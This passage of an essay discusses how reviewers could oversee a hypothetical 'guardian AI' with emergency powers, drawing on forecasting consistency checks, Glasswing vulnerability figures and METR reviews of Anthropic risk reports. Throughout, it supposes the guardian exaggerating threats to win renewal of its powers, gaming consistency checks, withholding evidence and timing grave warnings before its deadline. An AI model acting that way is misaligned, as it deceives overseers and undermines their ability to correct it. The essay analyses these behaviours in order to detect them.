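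*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) uses this kind of guaranteed profit to measure how inconsistent a forecaster is. It tests forecasters on large numbers of automatically generated related questions and finds that those with fewer contradictions tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. Consistency is therefore a useful early sign of skill, particularly for forecasts that will take years to resolve.

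Consistency doesn't prove that a forecast is true. A guardian that gives a 90% chance of an attack and a 10% chance of none is consistent, and so is one that gives 1% and 99%. The evidence linking consistency to accuracy also comes from forecasters that had no reason to deceive anyone. A guardian that knew about the checks could adjust its answers to remove the contradictions before anyone saw them. A contradiction doesn't prove dishonesty either. *Telling the Future* notes that AI forecasters sometimes misapply probability.

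The checks are most useful when they connect a claim reviewers can't test to one they can. If the guardian predicts a million deaths from the seized pathogen, and elsewhere estimates that the disease would kill 2% of those infected, its estimates imply 50 million infections. An epidemiologist may have an informed opinion about whether 50 million is plausible. To keep an exaggerated death toll consistent, the guardian would have to exaggerate every figure connected to it, including some that other people have the expertise to assess.

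### Software flaws that AI found

AI systems already do protective work on a large scale by looking for flaws in software. In April 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model so they can find flaws in critical software before attackers do. Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and keeps a public ledger of the results.

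People can check whether a flaw exists. Outside reviewers had examined 6,376 of the findings by 2 November and confirmed 6,009 of them, or 94.2%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). This figure needs some care because some earlier verdicts must have changed. Since late August, the number of confirmed findings had grown by 1,433, but the number reviewed had grown by only 1,368. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, however, rejected 19 of the 25 reports they assessed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by a security company. The 94.2% doesn't cover those reports, which came from a newer service that leaves the checking to maintainers.

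Whether anyone would have attacked a flaw is not something people can check once the flaw is gone. A simple estimate would multiply the number of flaws by the share that attackers normally exploit. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that this share has stayed near 1.4% of all recorded flaws. The result depends almost entirely on which flaws go into the calculation:

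| Flaws counted | Number | 1.4% of them |
|---|---|---|
| Marked fixed in the public ledger | 217 | 3 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 | 68 |
| All candidates from Anthropic's scanning | 37,966 | 532 |
| Verified by Glasswing partners, from a survey | 129,000 | 1,806 |
| Anthropic's guess at the full total, five times the survey figure | 645,000 | 9,030 |

The figures in the first two rows come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), and those in the last two from CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. A critic could say the project has prevented the exploitation of three flaws, and a supporter could say 9,000. Reporting a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it, so the second row and most of the third cannot be counted as prevention. But the figure in the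 first row is too low. VulnCheck has traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed, and KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that flaws which partners such as Microsoft repair quietly in their own software never appear in the ledger.

The 1.4% may not fit these flaws either, because it describes flaws that have been published and, in most cases, repaired. Publication tells attackers where to look, while repairs stop them, so the rate without either could be higher or lower. A flaw that only a very capable AI could find might have stayed hidden for decades. But attackers can use AI too, and other people do seem to find the same flaws. About 1,650 of the ledger's 7,349 public entries, or 23%, are duplicates, which VulnCheck attributes to others reporting the flaws first while the ledger's reports waited. The flaws also vary greatly in importance,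 and one in a system that much of the internet depends on could matter more than thousands of others.

Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws, or 0.45%, which VulnCheck's review also treats as a sign that the danger was overstated. At the usual rate we would expect about six, and chance alone would produce two or fewer only about 5% of the time. But many of the flaws are recent, so attackers have had less time to use them, and early repair would also lower the number. The prevention paradox therefore applies, because we would see this result if the flaws were unattractive to attackers but might also see it if the programme were working.

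The backlog could help decide between these explanations. The 4,866 reported flaws without a recorded repair are an accidental comparison group. If attackers exploit flaws of this kind at the usual rate, about 68 of them should eventually come under attack. The comparison would be rough, because maintainers probably repair the worst flaws first and some repairs are missing from the ledger, but it would still be better evidence than the base rate. A guardian AI that issued far more warnings than anyone could act on would leave a similar backlog.

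### Reports that an AI company writes about itself

A guardian that wants to keep its powers has a reason to overstate threats, but self-assessments can also understate them. Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its own models, including the risk that AI speeds up AI research so much that safety work can't keep up. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company has set a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one, and plans to tighten security and monitoring by then. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this point.

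METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It also finds that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On 10 November the company announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what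 it had observed in current models.

None of this shows that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. The range around METR's estimate extends well below two as well as above it, and the company invited the review. But METR (2026) had already found in May that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was low.

A guardian AI would probably have to report both on outside threats, where alarm helps its case for renewal, and on the dangers of its own powers, where alarm hurts that case. If reviewers had learned to expect exaggeration and halved every risk it reported, they would correct its reports on outside threats but further understate the dangers of its own powers.

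### Evaluators inside the organisation

METR could correct the August report only because its staff saw data that outsiders could not. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but readers can't follow most of the reasoning behind that figure. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have reached a different number.

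Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. A guardian AI could give much the same reasons for not revealing how it finds hidden laboratories, and it would often be right. Reviewers can do no better than follow METR, which listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss, so that readers know roughly how much they are taking on trust.

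The terms of such reviews have been improving. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it made no redactions. For the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic has since given six METR staff employee-like access, and says it can require narrow redactions but can't veto what they publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR.

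Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) objects that bank examiners meet much stricter standards of independence, while access for the evaluator METR depends on company policy. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it receives access and free use of the models, which a company could withdraw. Evaluators of a guardian AI would need a legal right of access that neither the AI nor its developer could revoke.

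Embedded evaluators help most with the problem that the guardian holds the evidence, because they can read the original logs, choose which cases to audit and notice what the guardian left out. They help less if the guardian knows more than they do. In the laboratory case, an evaluator who can see every measurement may still be unable to judge whether the pathogen would have killed a million people.

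### A second AI

Another AI might be able to judge whether the guardian's past warnings were real, but the guardian itself or a copy of it would be the least independent choice. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section, "Claude's review of this risk assessment", with a model's comments on an assessment of Anthropic's models. Such a review may catch mistakes in the argument, but it can't be expected to reveal the model's own blind spots.

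A separately developed AI would be better, but how much better depends on how many errors the two systems share. Suppose each correctly recognises 90% of real threats and raises a false alarm for 10% of imagined ones. A reviewer who starts undecided and hears one alarm should be 90% confident that the threat is real. If the systems' errors are independent, both will raise a false alarm for only 1% of imagined threats, so hearing two alarms should raise the reviewer's confidence to 99%. But if half of each system's false alarms come from a mistake that both make, both will raise a false alarm for about 5% of imagined threats, and the reviewer's confidence should rise to only 94%.

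AI models are likely to share mistakes because their developers train them on much of the same text. AI forecasters from different firms also rely on a small number of underlying language models, so the three that Bright Line Watch publishes may not be three independent opinions. Astral Codex Ten describes a possible example. The best human and AI forecasters have all underestimated AI progress year after year, and in summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of math problems, by the end of the year. A reviewer who relied on their agreement would have been badly wrong.

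Reviewers can measure some of the overlap between the two systems' errors. They could give both systems 2,000 questions with known answers. If each gets 10% wrong and the errors are independent, they should miss about 20 of the same questions. If they miss about 105 of the same questions, half of each system's errors come from a common source. Their errors may overlap more on engineered pandemics than on the test questions, though, since both would have learned about pandemics from the same few papers.

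The second AI also needs its own data, and it should give its answer before it sees the guardian's. If it is another guardian whose powers depend on the public's fear of attacks, both systems gain from exaggerating threats, even if they don't coordinate. If reviewers instead reward the second AI for finding errors, it has a reason to dismiss real threats. It would be safer if the second AI's position didn't depend on its verdict.

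### Expiry by default

Making powers expire unless reviewers renew them matters more for a guardian than for most agencies, because a record without incidents is such weak evidence either way. The outcome of a review therefore depends largely on who has to make the case. Expiry gives that task to the guardian, which holds most of the evidence and can most easily produce it.

Real protection could end because reviewers run out of time or can't agree. Other agencies may no longer be able to take over, particularly if they have relied on the guardian for years. A sensible law would keep those agencies staffed and let the most intrusive powers expire first. It would also have to ensure that the powers end, which did not happen when Section 702 lapsed.

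A renewal deadline also gives the guardian a reason to issue grave warnings just before it, and reviewers can check for a cluster there. If ten such warnings fell at random over a five-year term, about one would be expected in the last six months, and the chance of four or more would be about 1%. A cluster could still have an innocent cause, since attackers who know the date might plan to strike while the guardian's future is uncertain. Sealed records would help separate the two explanations by showing whether the guardian had detected these attackers years earlier but called them a grave threat only when its renewal was near.
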